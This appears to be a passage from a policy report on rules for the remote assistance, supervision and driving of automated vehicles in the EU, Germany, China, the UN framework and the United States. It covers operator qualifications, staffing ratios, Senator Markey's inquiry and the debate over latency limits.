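The EU's valet parking rules cover cars that rely on sensors in the car park. They require the outside information to be available, compatible and secure while the car is using it. That requirement would also suit the proposal for checking a classifier over 5G, but it applies only to parking and doesn't specify a backup for when the information stops arriving.

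BSI Flex 1886 gives guidance on the whole remote operation system, including the vehicle, the control centre and the connection between them. Designers can use it to find weaknesses, but the law does not generally require them to follow it.

The UN regulation refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to a proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. The proposal is to define remote monitoring, assistance and intervention as well. In November 2026, the United States, China, the EU and four other parties sought a mandate to prepare amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029. An agreed UN position on remote help could therefore be years away.

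### Who may assist or drive

Since 2022, Germany has required technical supervisors to have a driving licence, training from the manufacturer, and either an engineering degree or a recognised technician's qualification. These requirements suit someone who has to interpret a vehicle's faults, but an engineering degree wouldn't necessarily help them notice a false video stream.

The EU's 2022 regulation allows a "remote intervention operator" to help a fully automated vehicle but not to drive it. A separate German ordinance permits remote driving under a trial system. Chongqing's law, in force since November 2026, lets a remote safety officer take over a vehicle through a cloud platform. None of these rules requires remote help when a vehicle's perception is under attack.

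Some Chinese cities also regulate staffing. Shanghai requires one remote safety officer per test or demonstration vehicle, but can approve one for every three. Operators there must also dispatch staff to an immobilised driverless vehicle within 15 minutes. At one officer for every three vehicles, a fleet of 3,000 would need 1,000 officers, who could respond to 300 simultaneous alarms without a queue. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty, but the comparison is rough because they only respond to queries from the cars.

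### The American debate

As of March 2026, the United States had no federal standard for remote assistance or its latency, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. All seven companies in his inquiry refused to disclose how often their vehicles receive remote help. Half of Waymo's remote assistance workers were overseas and needed only a local driving licence.

On 31 March, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) said he would soon introduce a bill setting standards for latency, reporting, and the location and qualifications of remote staff. The statement gave no maximum latency. Markey also asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' practices.

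Since July 2026, California law has required manufacturers to provide a dedicated phone line for emergency officials. If officials order vehicles to leave or avoid an area, the manufacturer must direct its fleet to do so within two minutes. Manufacturers therefore need a channel for commanding many vehicles quickly, which makes the security of that channel more important.

The companies oppose strict latency rules, arguing that the car remains responsible for driving and can wait, stop or refuse if advice is late or dangerous. On this view, regulators should test what the car can do by itself instead of setting a maximum delay for advice.

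This argument is strong when the car's perception is working, because the person's response time is usually far longer than the link's delay. A latency or location rule probably wouldn't have prevented the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin either. Reporting rules could at least show how often such errors happen.

The companies' argument is weaker once an attack has disabled the car's perception. Markey's office similarly objects that the companies assume a car can reach the roadside without remote guidance. The companies' argument also doesn't cover Tesla's remote driving.

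Under a rule that makes the car's onboard systems responsible for a safe stop, the regulator could require a manufacturer to switch off the car's main perception network and its remote link at the same time, then show that the car still stops safely on the kinds of road where it operates.
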